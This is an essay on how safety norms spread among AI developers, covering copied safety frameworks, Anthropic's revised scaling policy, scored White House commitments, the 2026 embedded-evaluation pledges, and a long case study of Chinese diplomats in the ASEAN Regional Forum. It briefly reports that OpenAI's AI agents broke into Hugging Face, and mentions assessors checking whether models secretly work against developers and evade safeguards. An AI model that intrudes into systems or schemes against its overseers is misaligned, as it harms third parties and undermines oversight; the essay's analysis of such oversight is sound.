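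Anthropic says that its own safety policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated these and other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Even if we accept this, Anthropic wrote the policy, so the example doesn't show what happens at companies that copied one. Anthropic adds that some other companies have since built similar classifiers against bioweapons, and cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. That would be copying that reached a product, but a company can copy a classifier without having a safety framework, and it may have its own reasons for wanting the classifier.

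xAI provides clearer evidence of decoupling. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August 2025 xAI published the final version, which dropped those thresholds and the commitment to outside testing, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

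xAI did not explain the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were justified. Drafts are open to revision, and the first thresholds may have been badly chosen. METR's comparison still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, because the final version describes some quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize". A developer can therefore keep an element of a framework while removing most of what that element required.

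Some developers had fallen behind on their safety commitments before most of these frameworks existed. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays a report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

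### When the original changes

A company whose safety practices others copy may later change them. Anthropic described earlier versions of its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

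Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, but has moved security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves to its recommendations for the industry. It also promises to publish a new Frontier Safety Roadmap and new Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals that are not "hard commitments", and the company will grade its own progress towards them. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why it decided to go ahead. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

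Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but it has not yet done so itself. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic can match at similar or lower cost, it will try hard to do so, though it will not necessarily delay for this. This last promise is close to a written policy of copying, except that Anthropic would first judge whether the safeguard was worth copying.

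Anthropic's main reason was that its restraint might achieve little on its own. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened. It had also found its capability thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards later models would need.

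The earlier accounting fits this explanation well. By its own account, Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 safeguards and put them in place. It withdrew the broader pledge when it expected that keeping it would become much more burdensome.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny. They also point out that Anthropic will still largely be assessing itself. But they doubt that it would ever have paused. An escape clause already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. They conclude that it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise that the company wouldn't carry out. Holden Karnofsky, who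 led the revision, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself.

I find the escape clause less reassuring than this defence suggests, because the starting point matters.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will add more if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two equally matched developers might each be willing to adopt an expensive safeguard provided the other has it. Under the old rule, both would start with the safeguard and keep it, but under the new rule each would wait for the other and neither would adopt it.

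Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They wrote within weeks of the change, too early to know whether this would happen. xAI had weakened its framework six months before, so it cannot have been following version 3.0. Showing that others did follow it would require comparing their frameworks from before and after February 2026 and finding out why they changed. There is reason to expect some imitation, because copying a relaxation saves money, unlike copying a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues add that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

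Even an accurate copy of another developer's policy goes out of date. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026, bringing the total to nine versions in less than three years. A company that modeled its policy on Anthropic's in early 2025 worked from a version that still contained the pledge, and nothing now obliges that company to keep or drop it.

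Laws are starting to make the framework permanent, which copying could not do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state bills that became law were mostly modest and mirrored what the industry already did. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, so a developer covered by the law can no longer simply abandon its framework. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own promises.

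## Praise, criticism and standing among peers

Under social influence, a developer follows a norm to win praise or avoid disapproval, and may privately think the norm is a waste of time. This requires other people to see what the developer does, whereas a developer can copy a rival's safety policy unnoticed. *Pathways to socialisation* (Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan, 2022) uses an older definition, under which social influence works through "the distribution of social rewards and punishments".

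### How disapproval reaches a developer

Suppose most developers publish a risk report with each new model, and one is thinking of leaving it out. Social influence can work on this developer only if it cares about the opinion of some audience, such as other developers, its own researchers or government officials. That audience has to believe developers should publish these reports, and be able to see whether this one did. Somebody then has to criticize the developer for leaving the report out, and the criticism has to lower its standing with the audience it cares about. A developer that expects all this will probably publish the report.

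Criticism can fail to change what developers do. An executive who thinks safety researchers are alarmists won't mind their criticism. Critics can't object to a skipped test if they never hear about it. Members of a forum may also keep quiet about one another's lapses because each expects to have its own someday.

In the earlier accounting, S is the value a developer places on its standing. Like M, it should count only what the developer would expect to lose by breaking the norm, so it depends on the chance of getting caught. If good standing is worth 8 to a developer and its audience has a one in four chance of discovering a breach, S is 2. A forum could raise S by making breaches easier to see, even if developers cared no more about their reputations than before.

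The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguishes persuasion, in which an actor comes to agree with a norm, from social influence, in which the actor conforms publicly without being convinced. Social influence should therefore weaken when others stop paying attention, which is why one of the two developers in the earlier accounting dropped the norm once the other members lost interest.

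Johnston also expects social influence and persuasion to work best in groups of different sizes. A larger audience can strengthen social influence, since more people can praise or criticise. Persuasion is easier in a small group whose members know each other well enough to argue and can change their minds without embarrassment. The Frontier Model Forum has six members and keeps much of their information confidential, so it is better suited to persuasion than to social influence. A member that shares little information can lose standing with only the five others.

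However, a larger audience usually knows less. A rival's safety team can tell a serious test from a token one, but most newspaper readers can't, so they depend on somebody to score the companies' conduct.

### Scoring the promises to the White House

Sixteen AI companies signed the Biden administration's eight voluntary commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents from before the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%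 of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had the least time.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
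| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper is inconsistent about how poorly companies scored on protecting them. Its introduction gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but its detailed results give an average of 23% and show Palantir with full marks. Weight security ranks last with either average.

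Companies did well where a good record also helps sales. All sixteen reported what their models can do, and such reports are hard to distinguish from advertising. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models against all the dangers named in the commitments.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company with excellent security could score zero for it because it kept the details secret, perhaps for good reason. Eight of the sixteen companies had no models that produce sound or images, so they satisfied most of the watermarking indicators without doing anything. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

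A company could therefore raise its score by publishing more, without changing how it builds models. Rewarding disclosure will mostly encourage companies to disclose more. Disclosure still gives critics something to check, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies imitate a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The gap may not show that the forum works, because its admission criteria already required a public record on safety. Membership also helped companies earn one indicator, worth 3.3 percentage points or about a tenth of the gap, for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September group, by 69.0% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the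 July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better from the start, in which case the companies that joined early were probably those that found joining easiest.

When it announced the commitments, the Biden administration promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities. It left office about three weeks after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, but the commitments remained in place. Researchers could test Johnston's prediction by scoring the same companies again with the same indicators to see whether conduct faded once the audience that had asked for the commitments was gone. They would have to allow for new laws and new models.

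### Whether a bad grade changes anything

DeepSeek and Alibaba received an F for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Such a grade is embarrassing if a company's customers, staff or government hear about it and take the institute seriously. A Chinese developer may reasonably care more about what its own ministry thinks than about what an American non-profit thinks.

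Grades are much easier to find than evidence that a poor one changed a developer's conduct. A company whose grade improves may have responded to the earlier grade, planned the improvement before that grade came out, or learned what the graders look for. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need internal documents from before and after the earlier grade was published.

Research on an older index gives some idea of how grades might work. Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how they respect users' rights. Kogen studied its 2018 index using internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. Wang and colleagues' summary of the study says the index helped social movements by giving them clear and newsworthy information. Campaigners could then use that information against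 a company that might have ignored the score itself. The effect of a safety index may therefore depend on whether anybody is organised to use it.

### Rivalry as a route to norms

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer wants its audience's approval. Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan argue that an actor can also adopt a norm thoroughly because it wants to compete with those who already follow it, which they call competitive socialisation. A lower-status actor learns the dominant norm from its rivals so that it can deal with them as an equal, and it doesn't need to like them or feel part of their community. One of their examples is Japan after 1868, whose leaders studied Western institutions largely to defend the country from the West.

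Their first main case is China's attitude to United Nations peacekeeping. China used to condemn peacekeeping as imperialist interference and refused to help fund it until 1981. In 1992 it sent an engineering unit of 400 to Cambodia. Starting in 2001, it set up a peacekeeping office in its defence ministry and built training centres, and later began sending combat troops. By January 2021 China had about 2,500 peacekeepers deployed, compared with 623 from France and 30 from the United States. It also paid about 15% of the peacekeeping budget, but the troops are better evidence of commitment because the UN sets each country's share of the budget by a formula.

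Russia adopted the norms of multilateral development aid in a similar way. In the 1990s it preferred to help other countries directly. It began working with the UN's development agency as a new donor in 2004, and in the 2010s it adopted the reporting standards of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that it did not belong to. It also trained future diplomats in how established donors work. Kobayashi and colleagues conducted about fifty interviews for the two cases, and interviewees in both countries said a main motive was to gain status and influence against the West.

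After the 2014 crisis in Ukraine, Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled it from the G8, yet its contribution to multilateral aid doubled between 2014 and 2017. This fits poorly with the view that conformity weakens when the audience for it shrinks. Kobayashi and colleagues concede that the prospect of joining the OECD had played some part in Russia's adoption of the reporting standards. This membership incentive cannot explain why Russia kept the standards after the OECD suspended its application.

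Even so, Russia wanted the countries that received its aid and the wider world, as well as Western governments, to see it as a responsible great power. If status was the main motive, it is unclear whether Russia would keep giving aid if doing so stopped bringing status. Kobayashi and colleagues treat new institutions, consistent practice and efforts to lead others as signs of deep adoption. These signs show that a state has committed itself, and a training centre may well outlast the reason for building it, but they don't show that officials have stopped calculating what the state gains, which internalisation requires. Both cases look closer to Acharya's Type III, in which self-interest and norms operate together.

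Companies resemble these states in some ways. A developer that started late could adopt demanding safety practices to show that it belongs with the leaders. G42's promise of annual external audits might be an example, though the promise may also have been easy to make. Developers also compete for researchers and customers who may care about safety. In meetings, developers can learn from rivals, as Kobayashi and colleagues say states do.

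The comparison with China's peacekeeping fails when a norm makes a company less competitive. Peacekeeping gave Chinese officers useful experience abroad and did not weaken China's army, but a developer that delays its best model for safety reasons may lose customers and revenue to the rival it wants to equal. Rivalry could therefore spread norms that bring prestige without much delay, such as publishing test results, while undermining norms that require a company to wait. China's change also took more than a decade from its first cautious steps in 1988, long enough for an AI developer to reach the frontier and go out of business.

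### The promises of September 2026

Rivalry spread one promise within a day. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He also pledged to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

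Mark Zuckerberg took a different stance from Amodei and Altman. Meta did sign the White House accord later that month, but it did not join the Paris call in November. According to OpenAI, the accord's signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. Meta may care about a different audience, or it may disagree. Amodei's example evidently put less pressure on Zuckerberg than on Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic for much the same customers and researchers.

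Developers win praise as soon as they make a promise and only have to keep it later. But by promising employee-like access, Amodei and Altman also gave their critics a standard to judge them by. On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, added to that standard in a public letter. They said that developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the evaluators' findings.

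Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day of the letter. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that each company committed at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly at first, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government funds. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and would use its own funds. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

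Anthropic later agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. Under the terms described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish its analysis, but it can ask METR to black out information in categories fixed in advance. This comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, at least on paper. The researchers' letter may have encouraged the agreement, but it can't have started the talks with METR, because The Straits Times reported them alongside the letter.

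OpenAI moved more slowly. In mid-September it said it would publish regular reports on worrying behaviour by its models, and released six. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI then issued four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

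Each assessor has a different job. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this work as a six-week pilot. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work.

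Apollo's terms give embedded evaluators far less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They cannot publish what they learn in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

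Apollo did obtain some important protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should then be able to see what Apollo couldn't confirm, which is useful even if the gaps are large.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is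 suing OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily gave credible evaluators access, but says it has not kept Altman's promise. He also notes that its announcement did not mention the promise and instead cited the White House accord, which was less demanding. A company can protect its reputation this way, by citing a standard it meets instead of one it has fallen short of.

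It is also hard to know how much of OpenAI's programme was due to rivalry. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents had since come to light. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. Altman's quick reply to Amodei is good evidence that rivalry influenced the promise, but by November OpenAI also had a court case and an agreement with the President to consider.

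### The audience inside the companies

In July 2026, before either chief executive made his promise, employees of AI developers put pressure on their own companies with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay. The timing suggests the letter may have influenced him, but the summer's security incidents could have led him to write the same essay without it.

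Employees are an unusually powerful audience. They can see which tests a company skipped and how managers discussed it, so they are much more likely than outsiders to discover a breach. They also understand the work well enough to judge it. Their good opinion matters more to the company than a newspaper's, because a researcher who resigns in protest may go to a competitor.

This makes the restrictions on OpenAI's assessors more serious. Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers find what they have missed. An employee who thinks a safety test was badly done could explain this to an assessor in ten minutes, but may hesitate if the assessor must tell the company first. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers, who know what employee access involves, were among those who found the conditions unacceptable.

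Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares in the company, and most want to stay on good terms with their managers. The company has some control over this audience because it chooses whom it hires. If the researchers who object most strongly resign, those who remain may be easier to satisfy.

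## Persuasion inside a forum: China in the ASEAN Regional Forum

Managers who have been persuaded that a norm is right will follow it even when nobody outside could find out if they broke it, so persuasion may be the most valuable thing a forum can achieve. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because a manager who has changed her mind and one who only wants to look cooperative will say much the same things in a meeting.

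Johnston made one of the most detailed attempts to tell them apart. He studied the Chinese diplomats who took part in the ASEAN Regional Forum from its first meeting in 1994 until 2001, using policy papers and interviews with officials, analysts and foreign diplomats. The forum could not reward or punish China, and its members mostly talked.

### How people change their minds

Persuasion, unlike social influence, changes what people believe or want, and it works only through argument and information. It doesn't necessarily make people more cooperative. For example, two companies could persuade each other that they are in a race neither can risk losing.

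Johnston draws on psychology to describe three ways persuasion happens. In one, people may weigh the argument itself. An engineer who thinks nobody would steal her company's model might read a rival's account of a break-in and realise that her own systems have the same weakness. This takes effort, so it is more likely where people meet repeatedly and keep hearing new information. It is less likely if the belief rests on many others, especially beliefs about an enemy. A manager who is sure a competitor cheats will find a reason to distrust any safety proposal the competitor makes.

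People may also accept a claim because they trust the speaker. They are more likely to believe recognised experts, members of their own group and people they like, and they tend to like people more the more often they see them. Newcomers rely most on these cues because they know too little to judge the argument. A view that everyone in a respected group accepts is more convincing than one that divides the group.

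Finally, some listeners are easier to persuade than others. Opinions based on personal experience are usually harder to change than those based on hearsay. People also dislike looking inconsistent, so an executive who has told reporters that a test is pointless will resist evidence in its favour. One who has just promised to run the test has a reason to start believing in it.

Johnston concedes that it is hard to separate these processes, partly because people think harder about an argument when it comes from someone they like. He still expects persuasion to work best when the subject is new or alarming enough to make the listener think, and when the speaker is an authority within a small, close group that the listener belongs to or wants to join. He also expects it to work best when the listener has few settled opinions that conflict with the message and is fairly free of instructions from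 above, either because the subject is technical or because the listener's superiors don't care about it.

The staff that AI developers sent to early meetings about biological weapons probably met several of these conditions. The subject was technical and new to most of them, and few are likely to have had settled opinions about it.

### What kind of forum persuades

Johnston also expects some forums to be more persuasive than others. He compares them on five dimensions, which he adapted from a classification of domestic political institutions.

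| Dimension | What should favour persuasion | The ASEAN Regional Forum in its early years |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A small group | 22 members, with some of the same people attending each year |
| Whose word carries weight | A few members whom the rest accept as authorities | ASEAN states led, and Canada had authority on peacekeeping, but there were no official experts |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus, declared by the chair |
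| Mandate | Discussion | Discussion |
| Delegates' freedom from their superiors | High | Fairly high for the Chinese delegates at first |

A consensus rule helps because members have to keep talking until the objectors can accept the result. An objector holds up everyone else and has to explain why, whereas under majority voting it could vote no and lose without compromising its principles. The rule also reassured China that the other members couldn't outvote it, which made it easier for Chinese diplomats to win support for the forum in Beijing.

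A forum's mandate matters because delegates who are dividing up money or negotiating binding duties usually arrive with instructions and defend them. They can think aloud more freely when nothing is at stake that day. But a forum that decides nothing important may persuade its delegates of things that never affect a decision.

The forum moved its most awkward subjects into unofficial meetings, which officials attended in their "personal capacity". Chinese officials openly called this a fiction, because so many of the participants worked for governments, but they went along with it. In these meetings, a proposal could lose its association with the country that first made it, and delegates got used to discussing it before it reached the official agenda.

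The political scientist George Downs and his colleagues thought that inclusive bodies like this one were badly designed, because sceptics admitted at the start would dilute the rules. They thought it better to begin with committed members, decide by large majorities and let others in gradually. Johnston replies that this assumes the sceptics will never change their minds. If discussion can change their minds, it makes sense to admit them early. Reasoning about the design of institutions cannot settle whether discussion can do this.

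### Teachers and their pupils

Martha Finnemore's *International organizations as teachers of norms* (1993) offers a different account of how such bodies change their members. Finnemore argues that governments may create a new bureaucracy to conform to an international norm, as well as to meet the domestic economic, political or military needs that most explanations cite. Her case is science policy, which the United Nations agency UNESCO encouraged governments to take up.

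Johnston credits Finnemore with examining how international organisations taught their lessons, when other researchers had mostly noted that a global norm and a local practice coexisted. But he objects that her account stops once the organisation has delivered the lesson to "rather passive students". It leaves out how the officials being taught understand the lesson, argue about it and sometimes reject it, so it can't explain why some learn it better than others.

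Likewise, a count of the safety committees at AI companies wouldn't show what their members think or whether anyone listens to them.

### A sceptical newcomer in a weak forum

China was a good subject for this kind of study because its officials started out opposed to the forum's main idea. The forum promoted "common security", which holds that states become safer by reassuring one another rather than by seeking military superiority. The usual view in Beijing was that states compete for power and each must rely on its own strength. Chinese analysts expected the United States or Japan to dominate the forum. They also worried that the forum would internationalise disputes that China preferred to settle with one neighbour at a time, which gave it the advantage.

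China was also new to most kinds of international bodies. A senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that before joining, China hadn't known its interests on many regional security questions, since it had never had to do the research. A newcomer should be comparatively easy to influence, and the forum was well suited to persuasion, so if persuasion had failed there, it would have counted heavily against the theory. Evidence that China had been persuaded would also have been informative, because its old view of security was firmly established.

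Even so, this is a single case, which Johnston chose partly because the conditions favored persuasion. He presents it as a test of whether persuasion is plausible, since Asia had too few security bodies for a proper comparison. We can't infer from it how often persuasion works.

Johnston set four requirements for showing that persuasion had occurred. The forum had to be one where persuasion was likely. After taking part, the Chinese delegates had to start arguing in terms closer to the forum's own. China's behaviour then had to change in line with the new arguments. Finally, material rewards and threats had to have played no part in the decision. The arguments had to change before the behaviour because officials who change their behaviour first may just be looking for a respectable reason for what they have already done.

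The last requirement was the easiest to meet. The forum had no sanctions, and Johnston knew of no government that had tied trade or anything else to China's conduct there. The United States, which could have offered the largest rewards, was unsure whether the forum was worth much.

### How the language changed

At the first meeting in 1994, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen spoke about respect between sovereign states, the peaceful settlement of disputes and the use of armed force only for defence. He said nothing about common security.

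In November 1996, Shi Chunlai, a former ambassador to India, used the term in a paper he wrote with Xu Jian for a forum workshop in Paris. They said governments should give up old ideas of security based on the balance of power. They were only partly converted, since they also insisted that any effort to prevent conflicts strictly follow China's traditional principles of coexistence.

Chinese officials and analysts suggested their own term, "mutual security", at a seminar with Canadians in early 1997. One participant explained that for you to be secure, your neighbour has to be secure too. Johnston suspects that "common security" was harder to defend in Beijing because it was too closely associated with the European security conference that later became the OSCE.

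Supporters of mutual security kept pointing to a treaty that China had signed in April 1996 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. It limited the size and type of military exercises near their borders and allowed observers to attend. Soviet negotiators had taken the ideas from European agreements, and the Chinese side had at first needed the terms explained. These officials' new language is more credible because the treaty they were praising restricted China's own army.

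An assistant foreign minister praised the treaty at a regional conference in June 1997, though he avoided the new term. In November, China's official paper for a forum meeting in Brunei defined mutual security as "win-win" rather than "zero-sum". Foreign Minister Qian endorsed the idea in December, about a year after it had started with the people who attended forum meetings. We would expect this sequence if the attendees had persuaded their superiors, but ministries also let analysts try out a phrase before a minister risks using it.

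The Foreign Ministry then sought better arguments by commissioning a study from a specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The specialist reported in December 1998 that China's own behaviour was one reason its neighbours feared its growing power. The study recommended that China take a more active role in the forum and came with an appendix explaining Western theories of cooperation. Part of its purpose was to help diplomats persuade other officials, especially in the People's Liberation Army.

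### The officials who defended the forum at home

The Chinese Foreign Ministry division that handled the forum had perhaps only eight or ten overworked officers, and a couple of them did most of the preparation. At first they were wary and unused to informal debate in corridors. Over time they became more relaxed and flexible, and Chinese specialists said the forum's habits had obliged them to change their tone. They were used to defending fixed positions at the United Nations, but forum members expected some give and take.

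More than one foreign diplomat in Beijing told Johnston that these officers wanted to tie China gradually into regional institutions, so that its leaders would one day be bound by them. The officers saw their work as educating their own government. Canadian diplomats reported that the officers sometimes helped other countries word proposals in a way Beijing would accept. According to a senior Canadian official, the Chinese delegates also left out of their reports home any suggestion that the forum might copy the European security conference. That conference dealt with human rights, and mentioning it could have turned Beijing against the forum.

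This is much better evidence of persuasion than a speech, because the officers took risks that their government had no reason to ask for, and diplomats who were only pretending to like the forum would have had no need to protect it from their superiors. But much of the evidence comes from Canadians, who had worked hard to involve China and may have been inclined to see success. Johnston calls the evidence anecdotal and says his evidence for a real change of belief is indirect.

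The diplomats were also less flexible under supervision. Before a meeting that China co-hosted in Beijing in March 1997, they had hinted that they might drop a proposal for observers at joint military exercises. The proposal was plainly aimed at the United States and its allies, which held such exercises when China did not. A large group from the army came to watch the meeting, and the diplomats kept the proposal.

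In January 1998 the ministry created a separate division for the forum. This strengthened the officers' position but made their motives harder to judge, because officials who argued for the forum were now also arguing for their own jobs. One official implied that the department had to defend its work against the arms control department, which might have taken over some of it.

### Whether it was cheap talk

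A government that trusts nobody could still praise cooperation in the hope that others would lower their guard. This would have been easy in the forum, which had almost no means of checking its members' conduct. Many American officials thought that China was doing this, and using talk of mutual security to discredit America's alliances in Asia.

Johnston tested this suspicion by looking at who used the new language. If the language was meant to undermine the alliances, the people who supported it most should also have been the alliances' strongest opponents, and China's efforts to undermine the alliances should have risen and fallen with the talk of mutual security.

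He found instead that the main supporters of mutual security were specialists in the Foreign Ministry and analysts with relatively pro-American views. They opposed any expansion of the US-Japan alliance, but they accepted that it existed and thought it might restrain Japan. The army was most hostile to the alliance, and mutual security was less popular there. The army had also begun making proposals directed against American forces in 1995 and 1996, before the new concept appeared.

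This is fairly good evidence that the people who developed the concept meant it, but not that everyone who used it did. Johnston says that hardliners later used the same language to attack the American alliances. The same could happen in a forum on AI. Researchers at one company might propose a testing standard because they believe in it, and the company's lobbyists might then support it because a smaller competitor can't afford the tests.

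### What China came to accept

China's behaviour changed, mostly in small steps. In 1994 it was the main opponent of a proposal for working meetings between the forum's annual sessions. In 1995 it accepted them, after objecting to the name "working groups", and in 1996 it offered to co-chair one. It also chose not to block statements that indirectly criticised its nuclear tests.

China resisted more when the forum discussed how to prevent conflicts, for instance by sending mediators. It had once opposed any such role for the forum, but by 2000 it was proposing changes to the text. It insisted on the consent of every party directly involved and tried to exclude Taiwan and its own border disputes. In 2001 the members accepted a paper on the subject that recorded substantial disagreements.

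Persuasion was mixed with other processes in several of these changes. When members began publishing papers on their defence policy, China's military leaders didn't want to appear to give in to pressure, so China called its first one a paper on arms control. A more detailed defence paper followed in 1998, after the drafters had looked at other countries' versions, and it broadly followed the Japanese and British models. Copying and concern for appearances explain these papers at least as well as a change of belief does.

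The objection Johnston takes most seriously is that Chinese officials wanted the same things as before and had simply learned that the forum was harmless. Johnston replies that the forum was becoming more intrusive, so officials with the old beliefs should have grown more worried. Instead, China's forum team grew more comfortable, while expecting colleagues at home to find the same developments threatening.

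His reply is only partly convincing. Everything the forum asked for remained voluntary, and China could still slow down anything it disliked. A diplomat could have noticed this too and relaxed without changing his or her beliefs. That would easily explain the government's new position, but it does not easily explain the behaviour of the forum team in Beijing.

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, extended the research to negotiations on disarmament, a nuclear test ban and conventional weapons. He again concluded that contact with other diplomats had led Chinese officials to accept commitments that limited China's freedom of action. This makes it less likely that the finding from the forum was a fluke, though the book covers copying and social influence as well as persuasion.

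### The sceptics and the South China Sea

Michael Leifer, a British scholar of South-East Asia, doubted early on that the forum could do much. In a 1996 study he argued that it depended on a stable balance of power that it could not create. If so, China's cooperation in the 1990s may have owed more to American naval power than to discussions in the forum. David Martin Jones and Michael Smith were harsher in *Making Process, Not Progress* (2007), arguing that ASEAN and its related bodies produced meetings and declarations without solving the region's security problems, and left the stronger states free to pursue their interests.

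The South China Sea is the sceptics' best example, though for a time Johnston used it as an example too. China had long refused to discuss its claims there with several countries at once. In 1995 it allowed the subject onto the forum's agenda and said it would settle disputes according to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Johnston thought that concern for China's image among its neighbours had played a critical role. But he also cited Chinese officials who said the forum had made the use of force less likely by giving them more diplomatic tools.

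Events since then count against the hopeful view. From late 2013, China built artificial islands on seven reefs that other countries also claimed. One of them was Mischief Reef, where it had put up a small naval post in 1995, months before the forum first discussed the dispute. In 2016 an international tribunal, set up under the same convention, ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. China had refused to take part in the case and rejected the ruling.

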